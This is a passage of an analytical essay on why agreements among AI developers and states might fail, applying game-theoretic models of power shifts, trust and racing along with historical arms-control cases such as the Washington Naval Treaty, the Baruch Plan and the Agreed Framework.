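If both sides foresee the problem, the rising side could give up some of its future strength. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, adds this possibility to a two-period version of the model. He proves that when the sides can bargain over the means of fighting as well as the prize, they never fight, however large or fast the shift would have been. In the example above, the rising side could give up enough strength that its rival's chance of winning falls by 0.05 instead of 0.1. Peace is then worth 5.05 to the declining side and 4.95 to the rising side, which would get only 3 from conflict.

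States have made bargains like this. After the First World War the United States was building a navy that would soon have overtaken Britain's. Chadefaux notes that to limit its navy under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States had to destroy 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and Germany put their coal and steel, which were needed to make weapons, under a joint authority that could monitor them and impose fines. Germany's economy could still grow, but Germany would have struggled to turn that growth into a sudden military advantage without France noticing.

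Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are more common than they seem, because states often hold back quietly to avoid alarming a neighbour. He may be right, but this makes his argument hard to test, since almost any peaceful period could count as evidence for it.

He also explains when bargaining over power can fail, and several of his reasons apply to AI.

A state cannot hand over some kinds of strength, such as knowledge, experience and morale. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because they mostly multiply the effect of material resources, which the state can adjust. In his illustration, power is *M*<sup>α</sup>*I*<sup>1−α</sup>, where *M* is material resources and *I* is immaterial ones. If α is one half and a developer's methods become twice as good while its rival's stay the same, halving the developer's computing power restores the balance. A fixed cap on computing power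 would therefore need regular adjustment, and whoever adjusted it would have to know how much the methods had improved.

Power can also increase suddenly. A state either has its first nuclear weapon or doesn't, so it may be unable to give up enough to satisfy its rival without giving up too much. Developing an AI system that could do research without human help might be a similar jump.

A third difficulty is that wealth turns into power. Chadefaux says China might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. He finds that when what two sides are bargaining over makes its owner stronger, war can occur if they value the future differently. The danger arises when the declining side is patient and the rising side is impatient, because the rising side won't make a large sacrifice now for the sake of peace later. A young AI developer that is gaining ground but needs revenue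 this year would be an impatient rising side, and the revenue would make it stronger because it would spend much of it on computing power.

Third parties make concessions riskier. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others, so it may prefer to fight, as Chadefaux shows with a three-player model. The model leaves out alliances, which might change the result. An American developer that slows down to reassure another American developer likewise loses ground to Chinese ones. Leaders also face opposition at home. An attacker tried to assassinate the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi in 1930, after he signed a further naval agreement that many in the army and on the right regarded as treason. A leader who signs an agreement can't bind a successor who values military strength for its own sake.

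### When a rival can arm in secret

A party that sees itself falling behind can usually move money from other uses into strengthening itself, which, as Powell points out, offsets part of the shift in power. If a party's power depends partly on how much it chooses to spend on strengthening itself, its rivals can also try to deter that spending.

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength and not from economic growth alone. In their model, there is no war if everyone can see the investment, because the threat of a preventive attack deters the rising state from investing. But if a state can arm in secret and present its rivals with the finished result, rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming. Preventive war in the model therefore requires uncertainty as well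 as a possible shift in power.

In the simple model, the declining side could attack a rival that it thinks is probably innocent. Suppose a rival that is secretly building up would cut the declining side's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, while an innocent rival would leave it unchanged. The declining side then prefers conflict once it thinks there is more than about a 28 per cent chance that the rival is cheating, even if it is offered the whole prize today.

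Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on ambiguous evidence because it could not rule out that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons, and because it expected the harm from a war to be small compared with the danger if Iraq succeeded. The invaders found no active nuclear programme. Other accounts put more weight on faulty intelligence or the Bush administration's ideology, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it.

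Uncertainty can also help keep the peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that, like real ones, must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Shifting power still causes some wars in this model, but fewer than in the standard models, because those assume that every state knows how power will shift. The two results are compatible because a state that is unsure how far a visible trend will go has a reason to wait, whereas a state that suspects a hidden programme may think its rival wants it to wait.

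Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), argues that slow shifts can also lead to war if they persist. Suppose δ is 0.95, which makes all the prizes to come worth 20 today, and the declining side's chance of winning falls by 0.06 a period for ten periods, from 0.6 to zero. The declining side can get 10 by fighting now. The rising side could wait ten periods and then fight, which is worth about 10.8 to it today even if it receives nothing in the meantime. Any peaceful settlement must give the rising side at least that much, so the declining side can get at most 9.2 from peace, less than it could get by fighting. Under Powell's condition, a single drop would have to be about 0.23 to cause the same breakdown. A small yearly shift can therefore undo an agreement if the parties expect it to continue for a decade.

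### How far apart AI developers are

Applying this to AI requires deciding what counts as fighting. In Powell's models, a party that fights secures its expected share of all future benefits. A developer that breaks an agreement and races secures nothing unless racing can settle the contest, because until then others can still overtake it. The test therefore fits developers best when they believe a decisive lead is close. It may fit states better, since one state could attack another's AI projects.

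It is also unclear which developers are declining relative to the others. The leader's advantage shrinks if followers can easily copy its methods, but grows if its AI speeds up its own research. Two developers who disagree about which effect is stronger could each expect to fall behind the other, and then both would want to race.

The leads look short. Amodei wrote in his November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in model intelligence, although it credits democracies with a substantial lead in computing power. Anthropic is an interested party in both cases, because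 a real but fragile lead supports the case for the export controls it favours.

The evidence that progress has sped up is better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports, and its researchers believed that much of the acceleration came from AI itself. At twice the pace, a four-month lead contains as much progress as an eight-month lead did before, so a developer's lead in capability can grow even if its lead in months stays the same.

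But METR looked at only one company. If Anthropic's rivals sped up as much as it did, Anthropic gained no time on them, and if they sped up more, it fell behind. After a year of acceleration, Amodei still described the American companies as only months apart, which counts against automated research having already let one of them pull far ahead. Chinese developers provide similar evidence, since their models were not very far behind despite a large disadvantage in computing power.

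Both observations could soon be out of date. When AI systems do the research, a developer with more computing power can run more of them, so an advantage in chips may matter more than it did when progress depended mainly on human researchers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guesses that Chinese companies have already begun to fall behind, citing faster research in the West and new obstacles to distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). He offers no measurements, but the guess is worth testing because, if it is right, Chinese developers are the declining side.

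Automated research probably also makes shifts in power harder to observe. Rivals can usually tell that someone is building a large data centre, but not that an AI system inside it has found a better training method. Security measures add to the secrecy. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive training into highly restricted computing clusters and plans to bring more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. There are good reasons to guard against theft, but the same restrictions stop honest rivals from seeing whether a sudden advance is coming. Debs and Monteiro expect parties to act on suspicion in that situation.

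On the evidence available in December 2026, AI research is moving faster and becoming harder for outsiders to follow. It is still unclear whether this has made shifts in power between rivals larger.

There is no accepted way to convert months of lead into a probability of prevailing, so the rates used here are illustrative. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Suppose a developer agrees to a six-week delay, its rival doesn't observe it, and each month of lead adds 5 percentage points to the developer's chance of prevailing. The delay lowers that chance by about 7 points, which is just enough to cause a breakdown in the simple model but far too little under Powell's condition. If recursive self-improvement raised the rate to 20 points a month, the delay would lower the chance by about 28 points, and no division of the later savings would keep the two sides at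 peace.

### What to ask of a draft agreement

A drafter should ask who will be stronger in a year, by how much, and whether the agreement can limit the difference.

Each party should answer the first question separately and in private. If both name the other, each is likely to want to leave the agreement early. The estimate of how much power will shift should cover the whole life of the agreement as well as the first year, since a slow decline can do as much damage as a sudden one. It should also include the agreement's own effect on the balance of power. For example, if all American developers paused for six weeks, they would stay level with each other but lose between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China.

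A limit on AI development can change which side loses relative power. OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence would cap capability. The leader would reach the cap first and then wait while the others caught up. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, and Amodei's estimate is right, they would catch up with the Americans 6 to 12 months after the Americans stopped. The leader would lose relative power and would have the most reason to break the agreement just before its lead ran out. A limit on everyone's rate of improvement would preserve the gap, so neither side would lose relative power, but the followers would have to accept staying behind for as long as the limit lasted. Amodei's proposed law resembles a cap in some ways. According to WPXI, it would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and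 security. Followers would close the gap while the leader worked on safety, unless they were slower to meet the safety standard.

If the agreement cannot limit the shift, it can still promise the declining side a larger share of the later benefits, such as revenue or access to the leader's models. Judging by the table, this could make a large difference. But Powell's condition rules out only the possibility that the rising side would start a fight to escape such payments. The rising side might still stop making them once its partner was too weak to object. Paying early or placing the money with a third party is safer.

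The timing of a limit on power matters for the same reason. In Chadefaux's model, the rising side gives up strength now, while its rival can still respond to a refusal. If a draft agreement lets a developer build freely for two years and then requires it to scale back, the developer will have the least reason to comply when the limit takes effect.

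## Checking what each side believes about the other's intentions

An agreement can pass both earlier tests and still fail because the parties don't trust each other. A developer may be unsure how capable its rivals are, and also what they want. Discussions of trust often conflate these doubts, though settling each one takes different evidence.

### Doubts about strength and doubts about motives

In the race for the first atomic bomb, the Allies knew that Nazi Germany was hostile, but they did not know how close its scientists were to building one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail. Fearon's private information is mostly of this kind, about a party's strength or its resolve, meaning how much it would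 endure to get its way.

A government can count its neighbour's tanks exactly and still not know what they are for. This doubt produces the security dilemma, an idea that the political scientist Robert Jervis developed in the 1970s. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes how it works. A state that wants only to be safe builds up its forces, which makes its neighbours less safe. They cannot be sure of its motives, so they arm too, and the first state takes their response as a reason to arm further. Mistrust can spiral this way even between states with no real conflict of interest.

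A developer could start a similar spiral by ordering a huge number of chips. It might want them to serve customers or test its models for safety, or it might be preparing to pull ahead while everyone else holds back. Audited test results would help rivals judge how capable the developer was, but not whether it would hold back if they did.

Talk alone does not settle either doubt. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would decide it was too far behind to compete. But the US Air Force already believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

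A rival learns little from a promise about motives, because sincere and insincere developers both have reason to make it. If developer A thought there was a 70 per cent chance that developer B was sincere before B promised to comply, A should think the same afterwards.

### How much trust an agreement needs

Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models how well-intentioned parties might overcome this problem. Each party is either sincere or exploitative, and knows only its own type. A sincere party prefers to comply if the other does, as in the stag hunt, while an exploitative one prefers to cheat whatever the other does. Kydd defines trust as the probability a party puts on the other being sincere.

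Suppose a sincere party has these payoffs:

| | The other complies | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **It complies** | 1 | −2 |
| **It cheats** | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose complying is worth 1 to a party if the other complies and −2 if the other cheats, while cheating is worth 0.5 and 0 in the same cases. If the party thinks the other will comply with probability *q*, complying is worth 3*q* − 2 on average and cheating is worth 0.5*q*. Complying is at least as good when *q* is at least 0.8. So even a party that would much rather cooperate will cheat if it sees more than a one-in-five chance that the other will.

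The threshold rises with the loss, *L*, that a party suffers if it complies alone, and equals *L*/(*L* + 0.5). It is 0.5 for a loss of 0.5, 0.9 for a loss of 4.5 and 0.95 for a loss of 9.5. A developer that expected to fall permanently behind if a rival cheated would need to be nearly certain that the rival would comply. It would need far less confidence if it could detect cheating within weeks and resume its own work.

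Two sincere parties can therefore still race. Suppose each puts the chance that the other is sincere at 0.7. The chance that the other will comply is then at most 0.7, which is too low, so both cheat and each gets a payoff of 0 instead of the 1 it would get if both complied. Neither has lied or reasoned badly. Each also sees the other cheat, as it feared, and may trust it less next time.

Even if each side is 90 per cent sure that the other is sincere, the agreement might fail, because a sincere party also cheats when it distrusts its partner. B will comply only if it is sincere and thinks A will comply too. If A is 90 per cent sure that B is sincere, it must also be about 89 per cent sure that a sincere B trusts it for the chance of B complying to reach 80 per cent. A developer may know privately that its rival's leaders are well-meaning and still race because it suspects that they distrust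 it.

More parties make the problem harder. Suppose five developers sign an agreement and one cheat can exploit the rest. Each developer then needs an 80 per cent chance that all four of the others will comply. If they decide independently, each of the four must be about 95 per cent likely to comply.

### Building trust in stages

Offensive realists argue that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and have to assume the worst. According to Yoder and Haynes, these realists doubt that friendly gestures help, because even a sincere state won't make a risky gesture, and a hostile state will make a low-risk one to win trust that it can exploit later.

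Kydd replies that there is always something in between. In his model the parties deal with each other twice, and the first round can have lower stakes than the second. A sincere party gains more from mutual cooperation than an exploitative one does, so it will accept risks in the first round that an exploitative party would not. Cooperation at those stakes is a costly signal, meaning an act that a sincere party is willing to take but an insincere one would lose too much by imitating.

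Suppose, using the payoffs above, that an exploitative party gets 1 from cheating a complier and 0.5 from mutual compliance, the reverse of a sincere party, with the other payoffs unchanged. If each side puts the chance that the other is sincere at 0.5, the first round reveals which type each side is when its stakes are between 40 and 67 per cent of the second round's. Below 40 per cent, the exploitative party complies in order to cheat later, and above 67 per cent, the sincere party won't risk complying. If that chance starts at 0.2, the range runs only from about 12 to 13 per cent.

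A drafter would struggle to hit such a narrow target without knowing the parties' payoffs. In AI, the stakes of the second round might also grow after the first round ends. A developer that expects a chance at a decisive lead in two years has a strong reason to behave well in a modest testing agreement now. Its good record would then be weak evidence of what it would do when that chance came.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all students, who played for small sums of money. The experimenters secretly assigned each player sincere or exploitative payoffs and told the players how likely a partner was to be sincere. As Kydd's theory predicts, sincere pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first round's stakes were moderate.

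But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Even with a two-thirds chance that a partner was sincere, at most 54 per cent of sincere pairs cooperated in the second round, whereas the model predicted that all of them would. This was an easy test, because the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile for a sincere player if there was only a 50 per cent chance that the other would cooperate. When trust started at one-third, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes.

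Excessive suspicion explains part of the shortfall in cooperation. Yoder and Haynes looked at sincere players in situations where cooperating had the higher expected payoff. Those who cooperated guessed their partner's type correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who defected. In one high-trust condition, the expected payoff was $0.91 for cooperating in the first round and $0.65 for defecting.

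The players were anonymous students who could not talk to each other, and Yoder and Haynes accept that policymakers might behave more as the model predicts. AI executives know far more about each other than these students did, but they also have more to lose. The experiment at least gives anyone drafting an agreement a reason to aim well above the calculated threshold.

### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

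Even if mistrust causes races, publishing more information may not make them safer. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that information about rivals' capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures the teams' enmity. When *e* = 1, a team gets 0 if a rival succeeds, the same as in a disaster.

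Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | No one knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

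Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones cut safety to improve their chances of winning. This danger is limited because a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too.

When everyone's capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. This means it takes just enough risk to stop the next team from trying to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

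The last row of the table is an exception. When enmity is low and capability varies little (low μ), the race is safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. Cutting safety can then easily make up for lower capability, so teams that know only their own capability take large risks. A team that can see it is moderately ahead doesn't need to take any, because enmity is low.

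In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research resembled the case of complete ignorance, because people knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. This is less plausible for companies that constantly test their models and publish the scores, so the practical choice now is between private and public information.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, objects to the model's assumptions that the highest score always wins, however small the lead, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The published version by Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxes both assumptions.

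Their model has two states and adds a measure, *m*, of how decisive the race is. If one state's score is 0.1 higher, it wins 62 per cent of the time when *m* is 5 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. The original model is the case in which *m* is infinite. In an example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above 6. When *m* is 6, a state with an average lead in capability would win about 95 per cent of the time if both sides took equal care.

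In a less decisive race, states that know they are close gain less by cutting safety, so public information about capabilities gives them less reason to do it. A state that knows it is far behind also knows that taking risks is unlikely to help. A state that knows only that its own capability is low keeps taking risks, because its rival may be weak too. When the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, both states take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with the other.

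Emery-Xu and colleagues recommend openness early in a technology's development and expect secrecy to be safer near the end, when small leads matter more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take to build, and it continued the work despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

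It is unclear how much a lead in the AI race matters. The 2022 draft suggests that it matters more if progress comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, and less if progress depends on finding new methods. A disclosure rule that made the race safer this year could make it more dangerous later, so an agreement should set a date for reviewing the rule.

Neither model includes an agreement, so each team uses what it learns only to decide how much risk to take itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can play a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can then make its behaviour depend on the other's. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about publishing a ranking of developers' capabilities, but much weaker evidence against checking whether each developer has stayed within an agreed limit.

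Both models also assume that everyone knows how hostile the rivals are, so they don't show what happens when a party learns that its rival is less hostile than it feared. But lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous in either model, whatever the parties know about capabilities. In the table, halving enmity cuts the risk from 42 to 23 per cent when everyone's capability is public and μ is 2. Evidence of good motives may therefore be safer to share than evidence of capability.

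### When intentions change

Even if one side could be certain that the other is sincere today, the other's intentions might change later. A company can get a new chief executive or controlling shareholder, and a government can lose an election. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but it had dismantled its programme by the end of 1991. Someone who knew its government's intentions perfectly in 1985 and assumed they would last would have been wrong within a few years. This change made other countries safer, but a change in intentions could as easily make them less safe.

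This objection holds even if Kydd is right that sincere parties can identify each other. It also makes doubt about intentions resemble the commitment problem behind the power-shift explanation, because B's current leaders cannot bind their successors.

Even a small yearly risk that B's intentions will change gradually erodes A's confidence. Suppose B is certainly sincere now, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that it becomes exploitative without anyone noticing. After four years A can be 81 per cent sure that B is still sincere, just above the threshold of 0.8. After five years the figure is 77 per cent, and A should stop complying. Reassurance goes out of date sooner when A has more to lose. If the loss from being exploited rises to 9.5, the threshold rises to 0.95, and A's confidence stays high enough for only a year.

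The best reply is that motives depend partly on things that change slowly, such as who owns a company, what the law requires and what voters will tolerate. If such things reduced the yearly risk that motives change from 5 to 1 per cent, A's confidence would stay above 0.8 for 22 years.

Law can restrain a party and also warn others when its motives change. Blandford argues that after the Second World War states signalled restraint by binding themselves to international security institutions. When a state broke such a commitment, others took the breach as a sign of danger. They formed alliances against that state, armed themselves or refused to cooperate with it informally. On this view, a treaty that nobody can enforce is still useful, because a breach shows the other parties that they need to reassess the violator's intentions.

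Domestic politics can also make a state's behaviour easier to predict. Yoder and Haynes point out that a government that has publicly committed to peaceful aims may face punishment at home if it abandons them. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and so take more care in a race. But in their model a democracy takes less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. A rival's political system is therefore not enough to predict its behaviour, which also depends on whom it is racing.

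Askell and colleagues observe that managers, investors and employees care about more than profit, and that technology workers have shown concern about the effects of what they build. They add that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Similarly, rivals who assume the worst about a developer could weaken the people inside it who argue for restraint.

Ownership gives outsiders firmer evidence about a developer's intentions. If a founder controls most of the votes, the developer's motives may stay the same as long as the founder remains, but they depend on one person. If shares are widely held, any one departure matters less, but investors may replace managers who give up too much profit. Neither arrangement guarantees good motives, and a stable owner may consistently exploit others.

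Owners can also sell, and legislatures can repeal laws. Rivals need time to react before such a change affects a developer's behaviour. An agreement could require each developer to give several months' notice before it changes its controlling owner or amends its charter, and let the others reconsider their own commitments in the meantime.

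## Telling the two problems apart: experiments and arms control

A failed agreement looks much the same whichever problem caused it. Somebody stops complying, each side says the other was never serious, and the race resumes. The difference is in what would have saved the deal. If sincere parties mistrusted each other, better information or a convincing gesture would probably have saved it. If power was shifting, the same information would probably have made little difference, and might even have hurt by showing the declining side how bad its later terms would be. Only a limit on the shift, or on what the rising side could do with its new power, would have helped.

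Historical cases rarely allow a direct test, because most rivals face both problems at once and nobody can repeat the 1946 arms control negotiations with better inspectors. Laboratory experiments can change one factor at a time.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Quek (2015) designed bargaining games to separate two of Fearon's explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit. According to the paper's supplement, the aim was to find out whether people's decisions converge on the models' predictions. The commitment problem sharply raised the rate of conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift.

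Quek's result fits the power-shift explanation, but it is narrow. The experiment could have missed a small effect, so it doesn't show that private information is harmless between rivals whose relative power is steady. It also provides little evidence about doubts over a rival's motives, which are a separate problem.

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested a more surprising prediction of the same theory. Patience helps an agreement in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but hurts it when power is shifting, so people who expect to keep dealing with each other should fight more then.

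Seventy-two students played in anonymous pairs. In each period, player A offered player B a share of a prize worth 1, and B accepted or rejected it. A rejection cost each of them 0.2, and a lottery then gave one of them the whole prize from that period on. B's chance of winning the lottery was 70 per cent in the first period and 30 per cent after that. Everyone knew these numbers, so an inspector would have had nothing to reveal. After each period the computer decided at random whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing was 70 per cent for half the students and 30 per cent for the other half.

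With the higher chance of continuing, B can expect about 2.13 from rejecting the first offer. Accepting is worth just 1.56 even if A hands over the whole prize today, because A will offer only 0.24 a period once power has shifted. With the lower chance, rejecting is worth 0.8, and an offer of 0.73 today is enough to keep the peace. B should reject any first offer once the chance of continuing passes 50 per cent. But if the game could last only two periods, B should accept a generous offer even at 70 per cent, because A would have just one period to exploit its strength.

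Each student played all 11 others in the session, and then played them all again. The table shows the percentage of first-period offers that B rejected.

| | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54 | 55 |
| All offers, second time through | 63 | 51 |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, first time through | 43 | 24 |
| Offers of 0.7 or more, second time through | 61 | 35 |

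Across all offers, the difference appeared only after the students had some practice, and it still fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.08, one-sided test). It was much clearer for generous offers, the ones that should have kept the peace when the future was short.

The students' choices matched the direction of the theory's predictions better than the exact predictions. In the model, B rejects every first-period offer when the future is long, and A makes an acceptable offer when the future is short. But in the second run of the short game, A offered only 0.63 on average, so some of the students who refused were right to do so. Others rejected offers they should have accepted.

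Tingley also ran the long game with a class of undergraduates, some before a lecture on repeated games and some after it. Those who played after the lecture were about 9 per cent more likely to reject an offer, although the margin of error ran from 5 per cent less likely to 25 per cent more. If experience does make people reject more offers, seasoned negotiators may be more prone to this kind of breakdown than students.

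### What students can show about states and firms

In Tingley's experiment, students earned an average of $17 or $24 for about an hour's play, and the instructions never mentioned war. Tingley argues that other people have no clear reason to respond to a longer future in the opposite way. That is a fair defence of the direction of the result, but the experiment can't be used to predict how often real agreements will fail, because it imposed a huge shift in power and announced it in advance.

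Experiments also can't show which problem is more common outside the laboratory. Tingley removed private information about strength and payoffs but let power shift, and bargains failed. In the trust experiment described above, Yoder and Haynes kept power fixed but left motives uncertain, and cooperation also failed. Evidently, either problem alone can cause failure.

A student also decides alone, whereas the people in a government or company want different things. Powell outlines a case in which two states would settle if each were a single person, but fight because of a rivalry inside one of them. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize, so A would settle for 0.54 and B would concede up to 0.64.

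Now suppose A has two factions, and whichever is in power takes 80 per cent of what the country gets. The ruling faction has a 90 per cent chance of staying in power after a victory, but only 50 per cent after a settlement. Fighting is worth about 0.4 to that faction, so a settlement would have to give the country 0.8 to match it. B won't offer more than 0.64, so they fight, even though neither country doubts the other and the balance between them is steady. A chief executive whose board would dismiss him for slowing down is in a similar position, and inspecting his rivals will not help him much.

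### The naval treaties, 1922–1936

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed the United States and Britain five tons each of battleships and battlecruisers for every three tons allowed to Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy, and largely halted new construction of these ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of talks on a replacement. The main limits of both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936.

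Information helped the parties reach the deal. During the talks, American codebreakers read Japan's telegrams and learned that its delegates, who were asking for 70 per cent of American strength, would settle for 60. The American negotiators held firm at 60. The treaty had no inspectors, but compliance was fairly easy to monitor because a battleship took years to build in a dockyard. There was some cheating, with several Japanese cruisers exceeding the treaty's 10,000-ton limit.

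But the agreement ended because Japan left openly, not because of secret cheating. Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, so better inspection would not have kept it in.

The power-shift explanation accounts well for the treaty's success. Chadefaux counts the treaty as a bargain over power itself, and its limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years. The explanation accounts less well for the treaty's end, because Japan stood to lose far more ground outside the treaty than inside it. Japan could expect to lose some ground even if it stayed, since the United States had let its fleet fall below the permitted strength and Congress authorised enough ships in March 1934 to bring it back up. But without the treaty, nothing would restrain the United States, which had several times Japan's industrial capacity.

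Japanese navy records suggest an explanation closer to Powell's rival factions. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), which draws on those records, describes a long struggle between officers who thought the treaties protected Japan from an arms race it would lose and officers who thought the ratio was humiliating and dangerous. The treaties' opponents won control of the navy in the early 1930s and forced out many of their rivals. Japan's intentions changed partly because of this fight inside the navy over the treaties themselves.

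After the limits ended, power shifted as expected. In 1941, Japanese planners estimated their fleet at about 70 per cent of the size of the American one and expected that figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. The United States had also cut off Japan's oil. Quek uses Japan's decision to go to war that year as a historical check on the laboratory results. It is a good example of a declining side choosing to fight early, but it helps explain the war, not why the treaties had failed five years earlier.

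### The Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, from uranium mines onwards. It would punish violators, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out controls afterwards. In December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out.

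The dispute over the order of steps looks like mistrust. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and each could see the other's proposal as a trick. Under the Soviet proposal, the Americans would have disarmed without any way to know whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Under the American one, Soviet leaders would have let foreigners into their mines and factories while the Americans still had their bombs.

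A shift in power explains the same quarrel even if neither side doubted the other's motives. The American monopoly was temporary, and the plan would have stopped Soviet scientists before they learned to build a bomb. After the last bomb was gone, American scientists would still have known how to make another. Even an American government that sincerely meant to disarm could not have handed that knowledge over to an international authority or promised that its successors would never use it.

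More information would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet Union already had spies inside the American bomb project. It started its first nuclear reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote, and tested a bomb in August 1949. Drawing on Soviet documents and interviews, David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if the Americans had been more open with him. Other historians blame Baruch's terms, especially his insistence on removing the veto, which several of the American officials who had laid the groundwork for the plan thought unwise. If Holloway is right, the Soviets might have refused softer terms too, though refusing them might have been more embarrassing.

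Whichever reading is correct, people drafting an AI agreement can learn from the order of steps. If the agreement made lagging developers open their laboratories before the leader gave anything up, they would be in the same position as the Soviet Union in 1946.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994–2002

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon, stopped building two larger reactors, and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, it was to get two modern reactors less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first of them was running. Both countries would also move towards normal relations.

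The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, but the rest of the deal went badly. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, deliveries ran late, and builders poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium, which is another route to a bomb. American officials confronted it in October 2002 and said it admitted having an enrichment programme, which North Korea denied. The oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

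On the intentions reading, each government took the other's hedging as proof of bad faith and hedged more. North Korea could point to the late reactors, and the United States to the centrifuges. Better reassurance in the 1990s, perhaps through on-time oil deliveries, might have stopped the cycle.

On the power-shift reading, the problem was the timetable. North Korea gave up plutonium production at the start, but the largest benefits were years away. It would later have to accept full inspections and dismantle the old plants, which would leave it with little to bargain with if the Americans stopped providing those benefits. Some American officials thought the North Korean government might collapse before the reactors were finished. If North Korea suspected that the Americans were waiting for this, it had good reason to keep another weapon in reserve, however friendly American diplomats were.

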